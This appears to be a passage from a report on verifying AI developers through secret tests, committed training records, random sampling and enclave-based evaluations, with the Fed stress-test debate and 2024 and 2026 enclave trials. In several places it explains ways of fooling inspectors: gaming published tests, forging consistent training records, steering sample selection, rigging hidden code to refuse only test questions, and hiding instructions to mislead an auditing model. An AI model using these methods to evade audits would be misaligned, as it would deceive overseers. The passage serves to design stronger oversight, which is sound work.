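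If the inspector announces its choice, the developer faces a certain fine of 100 for ignoring that requirement and no fine for ignoring the others. It therefore meets the announced requirement at either cost and neglects the other nine. (Volkswagen's cars, which met the emissions limits in the official test but not on the road, are an extreme case.) As a middle course, the inspector can name four requirements and secretly check one. Ignoring any of the four then carries an expected fine of 25, so the developer meets all four even if each costs 20.

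| Cost of meeting each requirement | Met if the choice is secret | Met if the inspector announces one | Met if the inspector announces a shortlist of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Secrecy works better than publishing when the cost of meeting a requirement is below the fine multiplied by the share of requirements that the inspector checks. An inspector that wants to keep its choice secret can therefore raise the fine or check more requirements. In this example, where meeting each requirement costs 20, the developer would meet all ten if the fine were above 200 or if the inspector checked three requirements instead of one. An inspector that can do neither should announce at least part of the test. Lazear reached a similar conclusion about schools, arguing that a predictable exam suits pupils who find learning difficult because a broad and unpredictable one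 would give them too little reason to study.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about expected costs, that the inspector finds every breach of what it checks, and that all ten requirements matter equally. Reputation would strengthen the case for secrecy, since a developer might fear a public failure more than the fine. If one requirement, such as a ban on training a model to design weapons, mattered far more than the others, it would make sense for the inspector to announce that it will always check that one.

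### Honest people who have to guess

The developer in that example knows all ten requirements. Secrecy can also hide what the inspector is looking for, and then even honest people have to guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, using the example of a bank that decides who gets a loan. Applicants can change some details of their finances, at a cost, to improve their chances. The bank expects this and sets a stricter standard, so even some qualified applicants have to make changes to meet it.

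If the bank publishes its rule f, applicants know how much to change. If it keeps f secret, they look at other people's results and form a guess, f̂. Write err(f, f̂) for the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when they respond to their guess, and err(f, f) for the share when they respond to the real rule. The difference is the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

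If it is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Ghalme and colleagues show that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from approval to rejection. Some of these people are unqualified, and rejecting them corrects a mistake that the published rule would have made. The others are qualified applicants who misjudged what the bank wanted. The price of opacity, which is the increase in the bank's error rate due to secrecy, is certain to be positive if secrecy changes the result for more than twice the share of people whom the published rule gets wrong. For example, suppose the published rule misjudges 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 12 percent. At most 5 points of this can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the bank's error rate rises by at least 2 points. Below this threshold, secrecy can increase or reduce errors,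 and in some of their experiments it reduced them.

They also tried the model on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few other results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In one simulated case, a borrower would have been approved on her original details, but she changed her application because most of the people she knew had been rejected, and the bank then turned her down. The applicants' reactions were simulated, and Prosper's own risk scores stood in for whether people would repay, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real lending.

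The result depends on the bank setting its rule as if applicants knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the bank could predict applicants' guesses about the rule, it could learn a good rule that accounts for those guesses. An AI inspector would repeat the bank's mistake if it tightened a threshold because it expected developers to prepare, but didn't tell them what to prepare for.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker that judges people one after another and revises its rule as it learns. People can see its old rules but not the current one, much as university applicants can look up past cut-off scores. The people being judged respond to a weighted average of the old rules, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

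In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the circumstances, where k is the largest number of different starting profiles that people could alter to look the same. When γ is 0.9, for example, 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Old rules influence people for a long time at that value, so people react slowly when the decision-maker changes the rule.

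The factor k arises because secrecy also makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn. People who can't pass a rule they know have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their real profiles. When the rule is secret, they may make changes in the false hope of passing, and up to k different kinds of people can then look alike.

Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly even after they adapted to it. A decision-maker that knew this rule from the start could use it every time and make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. Secrecy therefore leads to more mistakes for an inspector that is still working out its rule and changes it often. The paper's lower bounds also apply only to decision-makers that don't randomise, so they don't count against the random threshold described earlier.

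These two papers make different assumptions about cheating from those behind Theorem 3.2, so they don't contradict it. In the lending and admissions models, people can change only by a limited amount, and the decision-maker can set a rule that allows for it. In the fairness audit, the developer can freely send the inspector any answers it likes without changing its real model, and no published rule can allow for that. An inspector should therefore consider how hard it would be for a developer to fake the evidence. Publishing the test does little harm if faking is about as hard as complying, but the test needs to stay secret if the developer only has to alter a few answers.

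### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recently had to decide how much of its test of the largest banks to publish. Every year it estimates how much they would lose in an imaginary recession. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), this year's test covers 32 banks and assumes 10 percent unemployment and a fall of about 30 percent in house prices. Since 2020, the results have helped determine each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the basic minimum. The Fed has long published the scenario and a description of its models, but banks wanted the full details.

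Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse in theory whether a bank regulator should reveal the model behind its stress tests. A bank that knows the model can game it, for example by buying assets whose risk the model underestimates. A bank that doesn't know the model may avoid investments that would be good for society, for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the secret test easier, but that also lets through more of the risk the test is meant to stop. Some disclosure can therefore be the better policy, for instance if a shortage of capital would do little damage. This case for disclosure depends on banks giving up worthwhile investments out of fear, and secrecy does society little harm if they don't.

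The Fed has now decided to disclose. Bank associations sued it in December 2024 over the secrecy of its models and scenarios, and in October 2025 it published the models and asked for comments. In February 2026 it froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 to correct the models first. On 30 September 2026 its board voted six to one to adopt the final rules, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

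The rules differ little from the 2025 proposal, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, an article on the Brazilian news site TNOnline. The Fed will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their total much. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This should make it harder to pass by hedging against one particular shock.

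Supporters of disclosure argue that the secret test was unfair and possibly wrong. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's bank supervision, told the board that the test had always lacked transparency and a meaningful way to appeal, and that its results varied unreasonably from year to year, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Another governor, Stephen Miran, said that the test had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring, American Banker reported. Bank associations consider public comment a legal requirement and asked the Fed to seek it on every change to its models, not just material ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026).

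Michael Barr, who previously led the Fed's bank supervision, cast the only vote against. In a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His example was "macro hedges", short-term contracts that some banks began buying in the late 2010s and that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little protection, because renewing them would have become too expensive once a recession had begun.

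The example supports Barr's claim that banks will game the test if they can. But they did so while the full models were still secret, knowing only roughly what kind of recession the Fed would test. The Fed's supervisors also noticed the hedges and dealt with them. This fits what Randal Quarles, an earlier head of supervision, said in 2018. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes him as saying that more transparency carried some risk of gaming, but that examiners could guard against it by watching how banks' portfolios changed. Neither side has measured how much extra gaming disclosure will cause. According to Barr's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital.

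Barr's other objections are about what happens after a test is published. Banks will complain about the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and say nothing about the parts that underestimate risk, so public comment could gradually weaken the test. The Fed may also respond more slowly to new risks if it has to consult before each important change. Barr says this happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks. Banks might also replace their own models with the Fed's and crowd into the assets that those models treat favourably, which would leave them all exposed to the same mistake.

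Barr sees the freeze on capital buffers as an early example of this stagnation. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he objected that banks would keep buffers based on outdated results even though the Fed was running a new test that year. Bowman answered that waiting would let the Fed fix faults in its models before relying on them again. Consultation may improve a model, but the regulator has to keep using old results in the meantime.

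Barr also warned that once the Fed has published its models, it can't make them secret again without materially changing them. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the models were a poor choice of secret because they are slow and expensive to replace. The scenario would be a better secret, since the Fed already writes a new one each year. Under the new rules, however, banks will also see a draft of the scenario in advance.

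Barr would have preferred to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set those through ordinary public rules and raise them to make up for the lost buffer. The test would only inform supervisors, so in his view the legal argument for publishing the models would disappear, and the Fed could vary its scenarios freely. He accepts that general rules would fit each bank's risks less closely than the test does now. AI regulators could similarly publish requirements that every developer can plan for, and use secret tests to help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

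## Choosing what to inspect after the developer has fixed its records

A random choice of records is the easiest part of a test to keep secret, because the inspector can wait to make it until the developer has committed to its records. Before the draw, the choice can't leak, even if the inspector's staff are careless or its computers are insecure.

### From commitment to comparison

The records of a training run are the checkpoints, the order of the data, and the logs of settings and software. The developer puts each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer then hashes the hashes together in pairs and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is called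 a Merkle tree.

Handing over the root commits the developer to every record at once. To reveal one record later without revealing the others, the developer supplies that record and the hashes that connect it to the root, about 20 for a million records. If a record is short or predictable, the developer should add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise, the inspector could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

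A random draw then determines which segments of the run to repeat. The developer opens the checkpoints and data for those segments inside a protected setting, such as an enclave, so that the inspector can't take the weights. Software there checks the records against the root, repeats the training and compares the end points. A missing record has to count as a failure, or the developer could claim to have lost every false record that the draw picked.

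The machine that repeats the work might be compromised. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya suggests that a fast but untrusted machine repeat the computation without receiving the developer's declared result, and that a small, secure device compare the two results. The fast machine then can't pass the check by returning the expected answer.

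The inspector can start selecting steps before training ends. Liu and Sharma's system commits to the steps one by one and replays each with a fixed probability, while training continues. Each record also contains a hash of the one before it, so the developer can't replace a step afterwards. Because every step has the same chance of selection, the developer can't use past draws to predict future ones. It never reaches a point after which faking is safe, as it could if the inspector gradually revealed a fixed set of segments.

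### The number of checks

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false, and that repeating a false segment always exposes it. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, and s independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^s. The probability of catching the developer is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the inspector checks 300, the probability P of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks give a probability of 26 percent, and the inspector needs about 3,000 for 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, 95 percent detection takes 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of segments that are false. The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so a run ten times as long needs no more checks if the same fraction of its segments is false.

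This result holds only if the developer commits to its records before it learns which segments the inspector will check. A developer that knows the selection earlier can record those segments truthfully. None of the segments the inspector checks is then false, and P = 1 − (1 − 0)^s = 0 for any number of checks. A partial leak is nearly as bad. If the developer knows 290 of the 300 selections, only the other ten can reveal a false segment, and P falls to about 10 percent.

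Sampling is also weak against a developer that needs only one false record. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for checking language models' answers, tests three of 161 parts of a computation, so it has a 1.9 percent chance of finding a single false part. Raising that chance to 50 percent would take 37 independent audits of the same false part, and raising it to 95 percent would take 160. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in training records, where a developer could join pieces of two different runs and present them as one, so that only the join is false. With one bad join among 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would find it 3 percent of the time. They recommend instead running tests that need less computation on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights.

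### Who draws the sample

The simplest arrangement is for the inspector to draw the sample, but then the developer can't tell whether the choice was random. An inspector working for a rival state could ask for the steps where the developer introduced a new technique, and learn the technique while appearing to do a routine check. An inspector could also take a bribe to choose harmless segments. Cankaya's design lets the developer label its hashed records by type, which helps the inspector ask for complete, meaningful records but also makes it easier to target those that reveal new techniques.

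Both sides can instead agree to use a public source of random numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, runs a beacon that publishes a new random number every minute. The parties name a future minute, the developer commits to its records before then, and a fixed rule converts the published number into a list of segments. Anyone can repeat the conversion to confirm that neither side chose the list. The parties must trust the beacon's operator not to rig the number or reveal it early, and rival states may not trust each other's agencies to run the beacon. Some beacons reduce this problem by having several organisations produce each number together.

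Joint coin-flipping needs no outside source of randomness. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described a version in 1981 for two people who distrust each other and are talking by telephone. The inspector and the developer each pick a random number and exchange commitments to them. They then reveal the numbers, and the sum determines which segments are inspected. Neither side can steer the sum, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. However, whoever reveals last already knows the result and may refuse to continue. The rules therefore need to treat a refusal by the developer as a failed inspection, and one by the inspector as giving up that inspection.

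With a public source or a joint flip, the inspector can't go looking for trade secrets, but it also can't follow up a suspicion about a particular segment. Baker and colleagues suggest that ambiguous findings could lead to a focused investigation, which might include temporarily sampling the suspicious area more heavily. The parties could agree on the conditions for this in advance and still leave the individual picks to chance.

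The developer can cheat by trial and error if the selection is computed from the root instead of from a random number that someone supplies. It can change an unimportant record, recompute the root, see which segments the new root selects, and repeat until the selection misses every false one. If 1 percent of the segments are false and the inspector checks 300, each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of success, so the developer would need about 20 attempts on average. Baker and colleagues warn of the same trick in schemes where a developer stores only the records whose hashes fall in a certain range. They prefer that the inspector sample blindly from a list of hashes.

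The method of selection can be public even though the result can't be known in advance. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another scheme for checking answers, proves a detection bound that holds against a developer who knows the selection policy. Its inspector picks some of the model's layers and checks k numbers in each. If it picks a given layer with probability p, and a fraction ρ of that layer's numbers are wrong, the chance of detection is at least

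p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

An inspector can therefore announce that it will check some layers more often than others. But if p is zero for any layer, the bound gives no protection there, and a developer who has read the policy will know where to cheat.

### Checking answers as well as training

The same procedure can establish which model produced an answer. Baker and colleagues propose regenerating a random sample of a model's responses to prompts, and Cankaya's draft describes a system for doing this between hostile states. Devices called network taps would hash all data entering or leaving the developer's servers. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the developer kept the data. Later, the inspector would name a random subset of hashes, and the developer would enter the matching data into an isolated room of computers on its own premises. At least three sets of machines, one trusted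 by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, would repeat the computation, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, make the check much smaller. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. The output a_j of neuron j depends on the outputs a_i of the neurons that feed into it:

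a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where w_ij are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The developer commits to the weights in advance and, after answering a question, commits to every neuron's output. The inspector then picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks this equation for it. It moves to one of the neurons that fed into that one, again at random, and continues back to the question itself.

Checking an isolated neuron in an early layer would usually fail to detect a substituted model, because the differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers. Following a path through the layers avoids this problem. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the path check distinguished the declared model from substitutes every time. Several attempts to forge a convincing set of outputs also failed, across millions of paths.

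The guarantee is much weaker if the developer cheats in some way other than swapping models. If it alters one neuron in a layer of N, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N, so the chance that a single path detects the change can't exceed 1/N in general. For a layer of 10,000 neurons this is 0.01 percent, and a 95 percent chance of detection would take about 30,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem. They argue that a low chance of detection per answer can still be enough if the inspector checks many answers and the penalties are heavy.

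This approach is attractive because its proof takes milliseconds to produce, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof that every step was correct. But each opening reveals some of the model's weights and internal outputs. An inspector who ran thousands of checks would collect a good deal of the model, so the openings would again need to take place in a protected setting.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs are slow, but random sampling may make them practical. Cankaya's estimate starts from a published system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 set aside for proofs could produce about 11,000 a day, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95 percent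 confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. The estimate is theoretical and assumes that every check of a bad request exposes it.

The overhead can be substantial even without such proofs. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports an overhead of 14 to 83 percent for AFTUNE, which records a model's computations and repeats samples of them in an enclave. Cankaya expects governments and companies will want the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

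### Rounding errors and false alarms

The formula for P assumed that a repeat always exposes a false record and never makes an honest one look false. Hardware makes both assumptions doubtful. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips often carry out additions in whatever order is fastest at that moment.

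Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible when a model is answering questions. A developer could use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't have this rounding problem, and record the random seeds and which prompts the model processed together in each batch. Cankaya argues that developers can keep their usual arithmetic if they avoid operations whose order depends on chance and log the chip model, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size. He has built an emulator that reproduces the rounding of one 4-billion-weight model, but he hasn't optimised it for speed. Exact repetition of large training runs is further off, and the inspector may have to set a threshold for how much difference to tolerate.

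A threshold lets some false records through. If a check exposes a false record with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^s. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which audits language model services, gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and each check has a 1 percent chance of detecting the cheating when it is there. Reaching 95 percent detection then takes about 3,000 checks, compared with 29 if each check were perfect.

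False alarms add up in the same way. If an honest segment fails 0.1 percent of the time, an inspector who checks 300 segments will wrongly flag an honest developer 26 percent of the time. After a single mismatch, the inspector therefore has to repeat the check or investigate. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspector's software. An agreement between states could collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if developers can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on stages of investigation that end in a clear finding of error or malice, though he doesn't specify the details.

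### Records that were false from the start

A commitment stops the developer from changing a record, but the record may have been false when the developer committed to it. Re-execution exposes a record that contradicts itself, but not a false one that the developer has made consistent.

Baker and colleagues describe training code that discards its calculations and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "training data". An inspector who repeats any segment of the training gets exactly the declared result, because the trick is part of the declared code. They propose restricting the code's structure so that it can change the weights only by adding a simple function of the gradients, the calculated adjustments that reduce the model's errors. They also recommend letting the inspector verify that the starting weights and data order are random, since many forgeries depend on choosing these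 carefully. A random data order isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. They accept that attackers may find methods that none of these restrictions prevent.

Sampling declared records also can't reveal an undeclared run. Cankaya's network taps would help at known data centres, because the inspector's devices would make the commitments and the developer couldn't leave traffic out. They wouldn't detect runs at a secret data centre. The taps also need testing against attack, and the developer could try to smuggle data past them, for instance by radio or along power lines.

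### Keeping records for tests that don't exist yet

An inspector can also postpone choosing a method. In delayed testing, the developer keeps its committed records, and the inspector re-examines them years later with techniques that didn't exist at the time of the run. The developer can't train against such a technique or pay someone to leak it. Cankaya notes that a developer may be able to game any single screening method, but that a cheat who expects re-examination has to anticipate what future software could find. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion for checks of code and data, where current methods are unreliable. A developer planning a violation over several years would have to consider that better methods might arrive before it finished.

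Anti-doping authorities have used this approach for years. They freeze athletes' samples and retest them when laboratories develop more sensitive methods. The World Anti-Doping Code allows ten years to bring a case. According to the International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for sports bodies, retests of samples from the 2012 London Olympics revealed 73 violations and led to the withdrawal of 31 medals. Many of the cases involved steroids whose long-lasting traces laboratories could not reliably detect in 2012.

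The comparison is imperfect because anti-doping authorities hold the samples, whereas an AI developer would usually hold its own records and could delete them when a new method appeared. The hashes would reveal the loss, but the developer might accept a mild penalty for poor record-keeping to avoid a severe one for a violation, so the two penalties need to be similar. The records also have to remain usable. Repeating a ten-year-old training segment would require the old software and either the old chips or an accurate emulator of them.

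Storage is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text of prompts and answers for a month costs on the order of 0.01 percent as much as processing it with a 70-billion-weight model. Keeping it for ten years would cost about 2 percent as much on the same assumptions, which include replacing the drives every year. Checkpoints take up more space. At two bytes per weight, 10,000 checkpoints of a model that size would fill 1,400 terabytes, or about $63,000 worth of drives at the price Baker and colleagues use. This figure excludes backups and the other data the developer needs to restart training from a checkpoint.

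Confidentiality is the greater problem. The stored text could include medical details or classified information, and some customers have zero-retention agreements. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, that small ones could be exempt, or that developers could delete records after a few days if the inspector found no discrepancy. Deleting records that soon would rule out delayed testing. Storing them for a long time would also create a problem for inspectors, because the developer's archive would include any secret test questions they had sent to the model.

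A developer could reduce the exposure by storing only a random sample, chosen blindly from the hashes, and deleting everything else. Future inspectors could still estimate how common a violation had been, but they would probably miss a rare one. The sample also has to be drawn after the developer has finished the work it covers. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could respond to each pick during live sampling, for example by repeating a request until the draw selects a version it is happy to keep.

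## Running a secret test on a secret model in sealed hardware

Delaying the choice of records doesn't protect test questions, because the developer's servers read them as soon as the inspector sends them. Inspectors could run the model on their own computers instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

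In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in which developers submit models to its closed testing environment. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST promises that no model will train on the test data. This arrangement keeps the test questions secret from the developer, but the developer has to trust NIST with its model.

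An enclave is a protected environment inside a computer, designed so that even the computer's operator can't read its memory. The developer sends in the model, the inspector sends in the test, and only the agreed result comes out, so neither side has to give its secret to the other.

### Memory encryption and attestation

The protection starts with unique secret numbers that a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD burns into each processor. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Someone who obtained a chip's secrets, or the keys used to sign the certificates, could forge signatures that pass this check.

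Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory with it. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it saves to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A cloud company that copied the memory or removed the disk could not read the data. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the memory key, so those copies stay unreadable.

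Encryption doesn't help if a program inside the enclave sends the questions out. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave still accepts remote logins, so an administrator could log in and change the program after the inspector has checked it. An enclave therefore needs a stripped-down operating system, with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and applications that have little or no ability to send messages. The inspector also needs proof that the enclave is running only this software.

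An attestation, a statement signed by the chip, provides that proof. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before passing control to it. Many systems store the result as a running value r and update it for each layer:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(layer))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Because the machine records each layer before that layer runs, a malicious layer can't erase its own entry. The chip then signs the recorded values, which engineers call measurements.

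A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what the correct value is. The inspector can read the published source code, but compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler writes the date into them. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and hash. A single honest outsider who gets a different hash can then expose a swapped program.

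A dishonest operator could also replay an old attestation recorded from an honest enclave. To prevent this, the inspector sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only an attestation that includes it. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in the attestation. The inspector uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the enclave it has just checked can read its messages. The inspector releases the questions once every measurement matches.

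Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the chip's internal software, because their source is closed. The inspector has to trust Intel or AMD for these, as it already does for the signature. The risk is limited because every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't install a special one for a particular inspector. The inspector can also refuse versions with known flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, applies the same idea to the software image the enclave loads, so users can stop accepting an image after someone finds a weakness in it.

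An inspector who verifies every measurement can still be running faulty software, because attestation confirms which software is running, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors (*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, 2024). The security company Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, when it audited an enclave system that Meta had built for AI features in WhatsApp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system read some of its settings after it had taken the measurement used for attestation. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of those settings to load harmful code without changing the attestation.

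### Two secrets in one enclave

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company, but a secret test of a secret model also has to protect two customers from each other. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described a simple version of this problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could start an enclave with a short program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires would read the program, check the attestation and then send their numbers.

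Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, can solve the same problem without special hardware, but the extra computing and communication can make it impractical for large tasks. The enclave is much faster because the millionaires accept a weaker guarantee, which depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not working together against them.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has built a program called PySyft to organise the same exchange between a developer and an inspector. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

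1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This side gains one power that the other lacks, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock asset, such as a fake model or made-up questions in the right format. The other side uses it to write and try out its code.
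4. Each side uploads its real assets and code through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand. They then shut it down.

The developer can switch off the enclave, but it can't see the answers, so it doesn't know when its model is doing badly and can't single out the tests it is about to fail. It could still stop a test because it dislikes the inspector, and an inspection agreement would need to specify what happens in that case.

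### Code that the other side can't read

The millionaires can read their whole program, but a developer and an inspector may not want to show each other their code. The developer's code for running the model can reveal the model's design, and the inspector's code can reveal the scoring rule. Each side then has to approve a program that it can read only in part, and the hidden part might copy that side's secret.

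Trask and colleagues' answer relies on large programs being made of small, familiar operations. A language model's secret design is a long series of additions, multiplications and similar steps from public software libraries such as PyTorch. Adding two lists of numbers, for example, can't send anything over a network. If none of the functions that a hidden passage of code calls can send data out, the whole passage can't either.

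The two sides therefore agree on an allowlist of harmless functions. Each side uploads its full code and blacks out the passages it wants to hide. A tool called syft-restrict checks inside the enclave that these passages call only functions on the list, and the enclave attests to the result. An inspector could hide a probe this way. A simple probe multiplies a model's activations by a list of secret numbers and adds up the products. The developer would learn that the code multiplies and adds, but not which numbers it uses or what the probe is meant to detect.

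The allowlist doesn't cover the result, which leaves the enclave with both sides' permission. Hidden scoring code could write pieces of the model's weights into numbers that look like scores, but the size of the result limits how much could leak. A thousand scores between 0 and 999 can carry about 10,000 bits, less than a millionth of the 16 billion bits in a model with a billion two-byte weights. Long written answers could carry much more, so the developer has an interest in keeping results short. The inspector's questions are easier to protect because the developer doesn't need to receive any result from the enclave.

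The allowlist also can't guarantee that the developer hasn't rigged the hidden code. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic to recognise dangerous-looking questions and make the model refuse them, even if the commercial version would answer. The enclave could prove which weights and code produced the answers, but the inspector also needs to know that customers get the same weights and code. The inspector could compare a hash of the weights in the enclave with the hash the developer committed to for the commercial product.

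Hardware attached to AI chips could make such a substitution harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would prove that a test ran on the relevant model and reveal only the final result to each side. They could also prove that certain automated tests ran at regular intervals during training, which would make it difficult for a developer to prepare a special copy for the inspector.

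The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests having a trusted language model read secret code in a sealed environment. The model could check both sides' material and report to each side only whether the other had kept to the agreement. Unlike an allowlist, it could take the code's purpose into account. But both sides would have to trust its judgement, and one of them might hide instructions in its code to mislead the model.

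### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried this kind of exchange in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides used public material in place of real secrets. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

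The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) able to work as part of an enclave. Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestations. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and questions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then fetched the real files over encrypted connections, ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

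The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone involved on a single call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4 percent. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the code. They found the security details hard to follow, and asked for a simple sign like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The researcher could see GPT-2's full design, which wouldn't be acceptable for a commercial model.

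Because the assets were so small and public, the trial could only test the procedure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) acted as the inspector and used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

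The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They were designed to elicit harmful answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who produced the questions had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the questions widely, even with the working groups that had defined the hazards.

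The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, on an Intel processor with encrypted memory and a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights into it. AVERI encrypted the questions before they went in and decrypted the answers that came out, which its staff judged. According to OpenMined, AVERI could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

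In the general design, the inspector receives only summary statistics, but in this run AVERI received the answers themselves. AVERI's staff could then apply the scoring rule without putting it in the enclave, which gave the rule extra protection. The developer gave up little, because any paying customer can also read the model's answers.

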